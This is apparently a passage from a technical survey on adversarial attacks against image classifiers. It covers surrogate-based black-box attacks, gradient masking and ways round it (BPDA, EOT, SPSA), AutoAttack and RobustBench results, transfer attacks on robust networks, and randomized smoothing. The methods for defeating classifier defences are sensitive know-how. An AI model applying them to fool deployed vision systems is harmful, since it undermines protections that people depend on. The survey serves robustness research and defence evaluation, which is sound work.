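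### Correcting the surrogate during the attack

If a transferred example fails, the attacker can add it to the surrogate's training data with the label the target gave it, which provides data from the region where the surrogate was wrong. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) describes an attack that does this. The attacker gets the target's labels for about 300 images resembling the photograph under attack, trains a small surrogate on them, attacks the surrogate and submits the resulting image to the target. If the target classifies it correctly, the attacker adds the failed example to the training set, retrains the surrogate, and searches again in a slightly smaller region around that example.

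They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the procedure must succeed within a fixed number of rounds. As the region shrinks, each new candidate lies closer to the last failure. The surrogate has learned to label that failure correctly with some confidence, and because its gradients are bounded, its output can't change much over a short distance. Eventually the new candidate is so close that the surrogate must label it correctly too, so one of the earlier candidates must have fooled the target.

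The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker can find an adversarial example for the surrogate in every round, however small the region becomes. If the target has no adversarial examples in the original ball, that assumption must fail at some point, and the guarantee no longer holds. The query budget also limits how far the region can shrink. In the experiments the region shrank by 1% per round, so reducing it a hundredfold would take about 460 rounds. The whole budget for an ImageNet photograph was about 500 queries, and about 300 of those were used for the first training set.

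With labels only and about 490 queries, the method found adversarial examples for all 100 test photographs on both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.153 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.361 for the L-infinity version of HopSkipJumpAttack and 0.180 for GeoDA, another label-only method. The method's perturbations are still large, about three times the 0.05 allowed in the Square Attack paper, and many would be plainly visible. The attacker also has to retrain a network repeatedly for each photograph, which reduces the number of queries but takes more computing time.

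The comparison with score-based attacks is harder to accept. Chistyakova and Pautov report that Square Attack fooled the transformer on only 26% of photographs within 500 queries, with changes of up to 0.25 allowed. Krone and colleagues allowed changes only a fifth as large, yet their median for Square Attack on a similar transformer was 102 queries. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but such a poor result with the larger allowance suggests that Square Attack was badly configured in Chistyakova and Pautov's test.

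## Why a defence can resist gradient attacks and fall to simpler ones

On some defences, PGD with full access to the model fails, while a black-box attack succeeds on the same images with the same permitted changes. PGD should do better, because black-box attacks have to use queries or a surrogate model in place of the gradient. The usual cause is gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them.

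### A model that rounds its input

Take a model with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two labels, A and B. The model rounds $x$ to the nearest 0.1, with halves going up. Write $r(x)$ for the rounded value. The probability of B is

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20\,(r(x) - 0.55)}},$$

and the model answers B when this is at least one half, which happens whenever $x$ is 0.55 or more. The attacker starts from 0.52 and may move it by up to 0.1, so any value from 0.42 to 0.62 is allowed. Suppose that A is the correct answer over that whole range.

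At 0.52 the rounded value is 0.5, $F$ is 0.27 and the model correctly answers A. By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$\frac{dF}{dx} = \frac{dF}{dr}\cdot\frac{dr}{dx} \approx 3.9 \times 0 = 0,$$

because a small change to 0.52 leaves the rounded value at 0.5. PGD moves by the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so an attack that starts at 0.52 stays there however many steps it takes. Yet a single query at 0.58, well within the budget, returns B.

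A model without the rounding and with the same threshold of 0.55 would give each input the same label as this model does, but PGD would defeat the model without rounding at once.

An attacker who has the weights can get a usable gradient by keeping the rounding when computing the output but ignoring it when computing the gradient, so that $dr/dx = 1$. The gradient at 0.52 becomes 3.9. With steps of 0.02, PGD moves to 0.54 and then 0.56, where the model outputs B.

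Black-box attacks can run into the same problem. An attacker who estimates the slope from queries at 0.519 and 0.521 gets the same score twice and concludes that the slope is zero. Queries at 0.47 and 0.57 give an estimate of about 4.6, which points in the right direction. Querying points further apart helps, and black-box methods often do this anyway.

### Three ways to hide a gradient, and the repairs

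*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of gradient masking caused by a defence's design and shows how to get round each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The repair is the one from the toy model. For a defence that passes the image through a preprocessor $g$ and then a classifier $f$, with $g(x)$ close to $x$, the attacker uses

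$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = g(x)} .$$

If the troublesome step is not close to the identity, the attacker replaces it with a smooth function that resembles it. The general method is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker must use the replacement only on the backward pass. In experiments that used it on both passes, the attack became many times weaker or stopped working, because it was then aimed at a different model.

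Athalye and colleagues used BPDA on thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defence's designers had combined the encoding with adversarial training, using their own attack for such inputs, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.031. The BPDA attack replaced each jump in the encoding with a ramp on the backward pass and cut accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept roughly 50%, so the encoding had made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which came from the designers' weak attack.

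Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. One such defence resized each photograph by a random amount and added a random border. A gradient computed for one size and border may be no use for the next, so the attacker averages over many random draws $t_1, \dots, t_k$ at each step:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

This is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The designers had attacked only a small fixed set of resizing patterns, and had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Their attack left 32.8% accuracy. EOT reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times out of ten.

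Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in very long computations because backpropagation multiplies together one factor for each step. If every factor is 0.9, the product after 1,000 steps is about $10^{-46}$, which rounds to zero in single-precision arithmetic. If every factor is 1.1, the product is too large to store. PixelDefend had this problem because it "purified" each image before classification, adjusting it pixel by pixel towards what a generative model considered likely. Its designers reported 46% accuracy and thought an attack on the whole pipeline impractical. BPDA avoided backpropagating through the purification and reduced accuracy to 9%.

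Another way to attack a defence that uses a long computation is to change variables. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, choosing $h$ so that the purifier leaves every $h(z)$ unchanged, and searches over $z$. The attacker then doesn't need to differentiate through the purifier. Defense-GAN replaces an image of a digit with the nearest one that a generative network can produce, and this search found adversarial examples among the generator's outputs. But the real Defense-GAN finds the nearest image only approximately, and its errors disrupted those examples. A second attack, which used BPDA, had a success rate of only 45%.

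These cases belong to a survey of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. Without added adversarial training, the six were left with between 0% and 9% accuracy. The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

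The original tests missed these failures because their searches were too weak. The range of permitted changes can't have been the problem, since the researchers kept to the changes that each defence's designers had allowed. Some of the designers had evidence of the weak search in their own results. Adversarial examples transferred from another network had cut the thermometer-encoded model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack had cut it only to 80%. A white-box attacker can also run the transfer attack, so the white-box search must have missed some adversarial examples.

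Athalye and colleagues listed that pattern among five warning signs:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
3. Attacks with no limit on the size of the change still fail on some images.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not.
5. A larger permitted change does not raise the success rate.

The rounding model shows the fourth sign. It misclassifies 35% of random points between 0.42 and 0.62, but PGD starting from 0.52 never finds a misclassified point.

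### Masking that nobody designed

Training can produce the same effect in a network made entirely of smooth, ordinary parts. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) how this happens when a developer trains against a single-step attack to save computing time.

Adversarial training with a single-step attack lowers the loss on the examples that the attack produces. This can happen in two ways. The network can become robust, so that no permitted change to an image raises the loss much, or the loss can become so sharply curved near each training image that the gradient there points in a harmless direction and the attack produces weak examples. Both outcomes bring the training loss near zero, and the objective does not favour the first. The second, which Tramèr and colleagues call a degenerate minimum, is possible because the weights being trained also determine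 the attack.

They tested an Inception v3 classifier that another team had trained in this way on ImageNet. A single step from the photograph reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack could find, compared with 19% on an undefended copy. The gradients were larger than on the undefended copy, so the loss had not become flat. Examples built on the trained network were also weaker against other networks. They made an undefended Inception v4 misclassify 31.1% of photographs, compared with 39.2% for examples built on the undefended Inception v3. The trained network had weakened the attack itself, rather than only learning to recognise the examples it produced.

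The table gives the trained network's error rate with changes of up to 16 levels out of 256.

| Attack on the adversarially trained Inception v3 | Photographs misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| Single step, its own gradient | 26.6% |
| Single step, transferred from Inception v4 | 36.3% |
| Two steps, its own gradients | 58.3% |
| Random move, then a single step with its own gradient | 64.8% |

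The network looks almost immune to an attack that uses its own gradient, which raises its error rate by less than five points over its rate on clean photographs. An attacker without access does better with the same kind of attack. But the last row shows that white-box access had little to do with the first attack's failure. The attacker there uses half the budget on a random move, which escapes the curved region around the photograph, and the other half on one gradient step. This fools the network on nearly two thirds of the photographs.

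Tramèr and colleagues proposed generating some of the training attacks on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training cannot spoil. The highest error rate under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, while clean accuracy fell by about two points. A larger network trained this way ranked first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition for defences against black-box attacks. But the method defended only against transferred attacks, and white-box attacks that used several steps or the random move worked about as well as before.

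Rounding can also mask gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks for voting data whose outputs were so close to 1 and 0 that the computer stored them as exactly those values. With the usual training loss, the gradient depends on the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so it was exactly zero for a correctly read ballot. On another network, attack success did not rise steadily with the size of the permitted change, which is close to the fifth warning sign. A modified loss function overcame the problem. Nobody had intended this as a defence, but a careless tester would have concluded that the networks were robust.

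### Testing without the gradient

One way to check for masking is to use an attack that doesn't need the model's gradients. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) did this with SPSA, a score-based method related to NES, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They define a model's "obscurity" to an attacker as the gap between the model's true worst-case loss and the loss that attacker finds. In terms of accuracy, if one attack leaves a model at 75% and a better one leaves it at 10%, the model's obscurity to the first attack is at least 65 percentage points.

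| Defence | Accuracy in a test like the original | Accuracy under a stronger attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression (ImageNet) | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and borders (ImageNet) | 36% | 1% | Gradients averaged over the randomness |
| Learned denoiser (ImageNet) | 75% | 0% | PGD through denoiser and classifier together |

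The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet. SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to within a percentage point of the 9% that Athalye and colleagues had reached with BPDA, although the two teams used different implementations. Because the two search methods are so different, a quirk of either one is unlikely to explain the result.

Unlike the other defences, the denoiser is a smooth network with usable gradients, and plain PGD defeated it. It had looked strong because its designers attacked the classifier alone, transferred those attacks to the full system, and called this their white-box test. It had also won the 2017 competition, where it faced over 100 black-box attackers who knew nothing about it. Transfer attacks can therefore overstate robustness as badly as gradient attacks can, in this case because the classifier alone was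 a poor surrogate for the classifier and denoiser together.

As a control, Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA on a network trained with PGD, following Mądry and colleagues. The network's accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. PGD is expected to be the stronger attack when gradients are sound. The result can't rule out adversarial examples that both methods miss. SPSA is also orders of magnitude less efficient than a gradient attack, so a tester who stops it after too few queries may wrongly conclude that a network is robust.

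### Nine defences against a surrogate

Some defences that do poorly in white-box tests might still be useful if they stopped attackers who lack the model's weights. Mahmood and colleagues tested this possibility on nine defences, most of them published at leading conferences. Better white-box attacks in earlier studies had already weakened several of them.

They measured each defence against having none. If $D$ is the share of adversarial examples that the defended model handles correctly, and $V$ is the share for an undefended network under the same attack, the gain is

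$$A = D - V .$$

A defence that handles 65% where the undefended network handles 40% has a gain of 25 points, and the researchers called any smaller gain marginal. The attacker trained a surrogate model on the defence's outputs, ran six white-box attacks on the surrogate, and used the resulting examples against the defence. In separate runs, the attacker had 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 1% of the original training images.

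When the attacker had all the training images, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points of accuracy under every attack, both on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). One of the seven, k-Winner-Take-All, is almost a pure case of gradient masking. It replaces the network's activation function with a discontinuous one to frustrate gradient attacks. Against attacks made using the surrogate, it did about as well as the undefended network, or slightly worse, in almost every run. The surrogate had ordinary gradients, so the discontinuities didn't hinder the attacks.

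Another defence, Feature Distillation, uses modified JPEG compression. Its designers tested it against a black-box attacker that could not query the defence to label the surrogate's training data. When the attacker could do so, the defence gave no benefit on CIFAR-10 except when the attacker had 100% of the training data, where the benefit was 13.8 points. On Fashion-MNIST, it generally performed worse than no defence.

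The exceptions were Buffer Zones on both datasets, The Odds are Odd on CIFAR-10, and Barrage of Random Transforms on Fashion-MNIST. In Buffer Zones, several networks classify differently transformed copies of the image, and the defence rejects the image unless they all agree. Its largest version gained 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 under one untargeted attack, but lost 17 points of clean accuracy. The Odds are Odd, which runs a statistical test for tampering, gained 31.9 points under the same attack. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that rejection helps partly because the attacker gets no usable label for a rejected image, which leaves less data for training the surrogate.

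A two-network version of Buffer Zones gained only 10.3 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the attacker with 1% of the images, and much more against attackers with more data. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the defended and undefended networks under the same attack. With so little data, the attacker probably trains a poor surrogate that leaves the undefended network mostly unharmed, so the defence has little accuracy to restore. The gains therefore measure how much a defence adds under a given attack, and they can't serve as estimates of robust accuracy.

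The study also left out attacks that rely on queries alone, because small amounts of randomness can defeat them, and it did not combine any defence with adversarial training. It doesn't show that the seven defences are useless in every setting, and Mahmood and colleagues say they did not set out to call any defence broken. A small gain doesn't prove masking by itself either, since a defence may never have given much protection.

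### Why passing the checks proves little

After 2018, many papers on randomized defences used the five warning signs as a checklist. If a defence showed none of them, its designers concluded that its robustness did not come from masking. Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that the signs might not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues found a case that the signs miss (*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, 2022).

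The defence, Parametric Noise Injection, adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add during adversarial training. Its designers reported that it passed all five checks. Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, allowing changes of up to 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, the noise raised accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy with the defence fell to 44.5%, lower than the accuracy without it. A vision transformer showed the same pattern, with smaller differences.

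The checklist probably missed this because the masking was mild. The noise blurred the gradients without destroying them, so more steps and larger budgets still helped the attacker, as they should. The five signs detect a search that has broken down. Here the noise only weakened the search somewhat, but that was enough to make a loss of six points look like a gain of ten. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checks, but concede that the checks may still miss some cases.

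Randomness can also hide the most useful sign, the success of black-box attacks. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. They trained only this front end, on adversarial examples, at a very low learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. It barely altered the image and contained nothing that should block a gradient. They then built ensembles that picked one of three models at random for each query. The figures are accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255.

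| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | PGD, front end treated as the identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
| With front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three plain classifiers | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The second row shows the reversal most clearly. Fifty steps of PGD with five restarts lowered the model's accuracy by three points, while Square Attack lowered it by ninety. Someone who ran both would know at once that PGD had failed because of the gradients.

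The last row lacks that clue. Square Attack compares two scores, which may come from different models in a random ensemble, and the third row shows that randomness alone is enough to disrupt it. Masking defeats the gradient attack and randomness defeats Square Attack, so the combination withstands both, although its true accuracy is at most 3%. Boytsov and colleagues got an even more flattering result by starting from adversarially trained classifiers. One such ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under the gradient attacks and Square Attack from AutoAttack, a widely used package of standard attacks. Its accuracy was only 18.2% when they attacked the classifiers without their front ends and transferred the resulting examples to the ensemble.

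A more direct check is to test the attack on a model that certainly has adversarial examples. The tester retrains the last layer of the defended network so that every input has an adversarial example nearby, so any failure to find one is due to the attack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, applied this test to the attack code from a defence's original evaluation, and the attack passed only 60% of the time.

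### Whether the fault persists

That defence shows the network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. The combining rule, CrossMax, subtracts the largest scores and then takes one of the highest that remain for each class. The defence looked more credible than most because it had survived AutoAttack. Also, when its designers ran an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation, the resulting image visibly resembled the target class, which people often take as evidence of sound gradients.

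Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked this simplified copy and transferred the resulting examples to the real defence. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255 as they added each technique.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, transferred from the simplified copy | 32.6% |
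| With gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% |
| With more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

The test used only 100 images, but a drop of fifty points is far too large to be sampling error. All the techniques were known by 2020. The attackers also made an error in the first version of their paper, where a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. One of the defence's designers found the bug. The attackers now save the finished images and check them with a separate program, which is a sensible precaution for anyone who claims to have broken a defence.

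The most disputed recent cases involve diffusion purification. This defence adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise over many steps, in the hope of removing the adversarial change too. The process is random, and storing every step for backpropagation takes so much memory that earlier testers approximated the gradient. DiffPure, the best-known version, had a reported accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10.

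Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the exact gradient instead. To save memory, their program stores only the image at each step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which takes more computing time. They also classified each attacked image over 50 runs of the purifier so that a single random draw would not decide the result. Accuracy was 42.75%. An earlier attack, which they checked with the same 50-run procedure, left accuracy at 61.57%, a fairer comparison than the 70.64% from DiffPure's own paper. On a second diffusion purifier, the exact gradient reduced accuracy from 67.65% to 35.29%.

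So about nineteen of the points lost on the first purifier, and thirty-two on the second, came from a better white-box search alone. The remaining 42.75% is only an upper bound. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test that left 16.8% after controlling the purifier's randomness. An attacker normally can't know the random draws in advance, so that test gives the attacker more information than a deployed system would, and the two figures aren't directly comparable.

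Attackers with less access have also done well against purifiers. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built adversarial examples on one short diffusion purifier and transferred them, without any queries, to eight other defences, ranging from a blurring filter and JPEG compression to recent diffusion methods. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with changes of only 4/255. They report that treating the purifier as the identity does not work on diffusion models, presumably because these models redraw the image, which is too far from the identity. A shorter diffusion purifier makes a better stand-in. But every system in the test used the same undefended classifier, whose weights the attacker had. The result shows that keeping the purifier secret offers little protection, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker who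 must also guess the classifier.

*Keep It Real* (2025) tested purifiers based on image compression. The accuracy of one, Hyperprior, collapsed under attacks designed to get round masked gradients. Others, which reconstruct the image in realistic detail, lost only a little accuracy. For one of these, the attack with true gradients was the most effective or a close second, as expected when gradients aren't masked. At changes of 16/255, however, an attack with an approximate gradient sometimes did better.

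## When robustness to white-box attacks carries over to black-box ones

Adversarial training has survived tests that broke most other defences. Athalye and colleagues failed to circumvent the two adversarially trained defences in their survey, and on a PGD-trained network, SPSA succeeded on almost no inputs where PGD had failed. Researchers have since tried many more black-box attacks on such networks, and most of the attacks have failed. This evidence depends on correctly identifying which networks are robust, which researchers usually do with a package called AutoAttack.

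### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, to fix two weaknesses of ordinary PGD: the tester has to guess a step size, and the gradient of the usual loss can vanish. The package runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

1. PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss and a step size that halves when progress stalls.
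2. The same procedure with a new loss, aimed at nine wrong labels one after another.
3. FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

All the settings are fixed in advance, so a designer can't weaken the test by choosing them badly.

The new loss deals with networks whose raw scores are very large. Let $z_y$ be the score for the correct label, and let $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ be the three highest scores. In its untargeted form, the loss is

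$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

If the correct label scores 10 and the next two score 4 and 1, the loss is −6/9. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the loss nor the network's answer, but the cross-entropy gradient would then round to zero, as it did on the ballot-reading networks. On one CIFAR-10 network with this fault, accuracy was 79.7% under the cross-entropy attack and 41.2% under the attack with the new loss.

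The table shows the accuracy that each attack left on four other networks.

| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' training, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Adversarially trained, ImageNet | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| Mądry and colleagues' training, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
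| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

In the first two rows, the gradient attacks find far more adversarial examples than Square Attack, which adds almost nothing to their total. On k-Winners-Take-All, the defence with the discontinuous activation function, FAB finds none and Square Attack finds more than any gradient method. In the MNIST row, Square Attack seems to find a few isolated peaks in the loss that gradient methods miss, which Mądry and colleagues had conceded their networks might have. These peaks lower the network's accuracy by only about two points.

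Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one network, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten points.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then used the AutoAttack package to build *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard. It ranks classifiers by their accuracy under L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and has a separate ranking for L2 changes. Because a better attack can always lower a score, the site also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The k-Winners-Take-All network triggered this warning, and 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered its accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

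Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers from the leaderboard if they have zero gradients, random components, or an optimization loop that runs on each input, because such classifiers often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. This excludes many purifiers. *AMRM-Pure*, a purifier by Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), optimizes each image before classifying it, so it seems to break the rule against optimization loops.

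The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under attack. Its designers trained it adversarially with 300 million synthetic images. The network trained by Mądry and colleagues' original method ranks 79th, with 44.04% accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the leader's accuracy under attack is 42.66%. The newest entries in the CIFAR-10 top ten are from 2024, so the ranking may lag behind current research.

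AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. The second-placed CIFAR-10 entry adds a step to the leading network that removes small variations in its internal features. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but 73.10% when attackers used BPDA to get round the added step. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% against adversarial examples transferred from the network it was based on. When a transfer attack beats a white-box one in this way, it is a long-standing warning sign that the white-box test overestimated robustness.

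### Thirteen black-box attacks on robust networks

Most papers on new black-box attacks test them on undefended networks. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 of these attacks, nine transfer-based and four query-based, on models from the ImageNet leaderboard. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, and any wrong label counted as a success. The test set had 5,000 photographs.

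LGV was one of the strongest transfer attacks. It trains an ordinary surrogate for a few more rounds at a high learning rate, saves copies of the weights along the way, and attacks the copies as a group. In Djilani and colleagues' headline result, its success rate fell from 87.39% against an undefended ResNet-50 to 2.17% against a defence from 2020, a smaller, adversarially trained ResNet-18. Those models differ in architecture as well as training, but the drop was similar when both were ResNet-50s: from 90.11% to 1.33% in one of the paper's tables and 2.92% in another.

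Two other attacks combine surrogates with queries. BASES attacks a weighted group of surrogates and adjusts the weights according to the target's responses. TREMBA trains a generator of perturbations on surrogates, then searches the generator's much smaller input space. BASES fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on 81.08% of photographs, and TREMBA on 89.56%. The next table gives success rates against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and against Swin-L, a large transformer that topped the ImageNet leaderboard at the time of the study.

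| Attack | What the attacker uses | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | Swin-L, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Weights and gradients | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Square Attack | Scores, 1,000 queries | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | Labels, 1,000 queries | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| TREMBA | Surrogates and queries | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| BASES | Surrogates and queries | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| LGV | A surrogate only | 2.92% | 1.03% |

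White-box access helps the attacker most, followed at a distance by access to the model's output scores. Quadrupling the compute for BASES and TREMBA made little difference, with success rates of 2.56% and 5.24% on the robust ResNet-50.

The figure for Square Attack is probably too low, because 1,000 queries is a small budget. Croce and Hein used 5,000 queries against the adversarially trained ImageNet network in the earlier table, and the attack reduced accuracy from 63.4% to 46.8%. It succeeded on about 26% of the images the network had classified correctly, compared with about 56% for the full AutoAttack package.

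The robustness also depends on the size of the perturbation. Raising the perturbation limit fourfold, to 16/255, increased TREMBA's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 from 3.56% to 32.67%, and LGV's to about 15%.

### Moving the boundary

Djilani and colleagues' results are compatible with the nine-defence study by Mahmood and colleagues, even though seven of the defences in that study gained little against black-box attacks. Adversarial training and gradient masking affect a network differently. Mahmood and colleagues left adversarial training out, while every model in Djilani and colleagues' main test uses it in some form. The models in that test also came from a leaderboard that excludes the designs most prone to gradient masking.

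In the one-input model from the discussion of masking, rounding flattened the slope but left the threshold at 0.55, inside the permitted range, so an attacker could still get a wrong answer by guessing. Adversarial training would lower the loss at the worst permitted input, 0.62, which would push the threshold above 0.62. The model would then never return B, the wrong answer, for a permitted input, so an attacker with gradients would do no better than one who guessed.

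In real networks, training moves the decision boundary out of the ball for only some images, so AutoAttack still fools the robust ResNet-50 on more than 40% of photographs. A black-box attacker has to find the same remaining adversarial examples with less information.

This suggests that white-box scores should predict black-box robustness, and they roughly do. AutoAttack's success rate falls from 50.53% on the adversarially trained ResNet-18 to 25.98% on the adversarially trained Swin-L, and Square Attack's falls from 20.58% to 8.65%. Among the largest models, though, greater robustness to AutoAttack brings no clear improvement against black-box attacks.

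One model, which mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one to keep more clean accuracy, breaks the pattern. AutoAttack succeeded against it on 25.48% of photographs, the lowest rate of the nine models, but BASES succeeded on 4.77%, nearly four times its rate on Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network is the cause, since attacks built on ordinary surrogates are well suited to it. Both BASES rates are low, but a designer who looked only at AutoAttack would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for this attacker.

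### Robust models as surrogates

Djilani and colleagues' tests favoured the defender because their transfer attacks used ordinary surrogates against robust targets. Mahmood and colleagues' attacker trained the surrogate to imitate the defence. Anyone can download robust models, so a sensible attacker would use those as surrogates.

When Djilani and colleagues did this, the success rate of BASES against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. The rate for Ghost, a transfer attack that randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections, rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. Across eleven attacks and four robust targets, the average success rate rose from about 1.5% to 7.9%. They report an average gain of 6.49 percentage points in their introduction and 6.42 in a later section, but the average calculated from their detailed tables is 6.46.

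One of the surrogates BASES used was a smaller Swin model, trained by the same team with the same recipe as the target. This similarity can't explain much of the gain, because BASES did about as well on a robust convolutional network of a different design (12.02%) and on the much weaker ResNet-18 (11.95%).

Transfer depends on how steep the target's loss is and how closely the two models' gradients agree, which helps to explain both results. Croce and colleagues found that networks of the same design are much smoother after adversarial training, which should make the target's loss less steep and hinder every attacker. Gradient agreement also depends on the surrogate. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 photographs and found that those of robust targets agree more closely with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures.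 They attribute this to weaknesses that ordinary networks share and that adversarial training removes. An attack built on a robust surrogate can't rely on those weaknesses, as one built on an ordinary surrogate does, and has to find others that remain after the training.

LGV's results support this explanation. It gained almost nothing from the change because its extra training destroyed the surrogate's robustness. The copies it saved had 0% robust accuracy, compared with an average of 51.5% for the varied networks that Ghost uses.

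Robust surrogates work badly on undefended targets. The success rate of BASES on the ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 81.08% to 17.94%, and the eleven attacks lost about 35 percentage points on average. Croce and colleagues also found poor transfer in this direction, but they reported strong transfer from ordinary networks to robust ones, which is hard to reconcile with the rates of 1% to 3% in *RobustBlack*. Much of their analysis used CIFAR-10, and the difference in data may partly explain the conflict.

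An attacker who doesn't know what kind of target they face can try both kinds of surrogate, though this takes a second submission. Publishing robust models therefore helps attackers somewhat. But even 12.55% is less than half of what AutoAttack achieves on the same network, so the white-box test still gave the more pessimistic figure.

### Guarantees that do not depend on the attacker

The leading CIFAR-10 network's 73.71% is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it. A certified defence provides a proof that no permitted change to a given image can alter the model's answer. The share of images that the model classifies correctly with such a proof is a lower bound on its robust accuracy.

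Randomized smoothing is a certification method that works with any classifier $f$. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image $x$, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose that $f$ answers A on a share $p$ of all such noisy copies. If an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The old and new clouds overlap heavily when the shift is small, so the share of A answers can't fall very far:

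$$\Pr\big[f(x + \delta + \eta) = A\big] \ \ge\ \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A remains the majority answer as long as the right-hand side is above one half, which gives the certified radius

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 < \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

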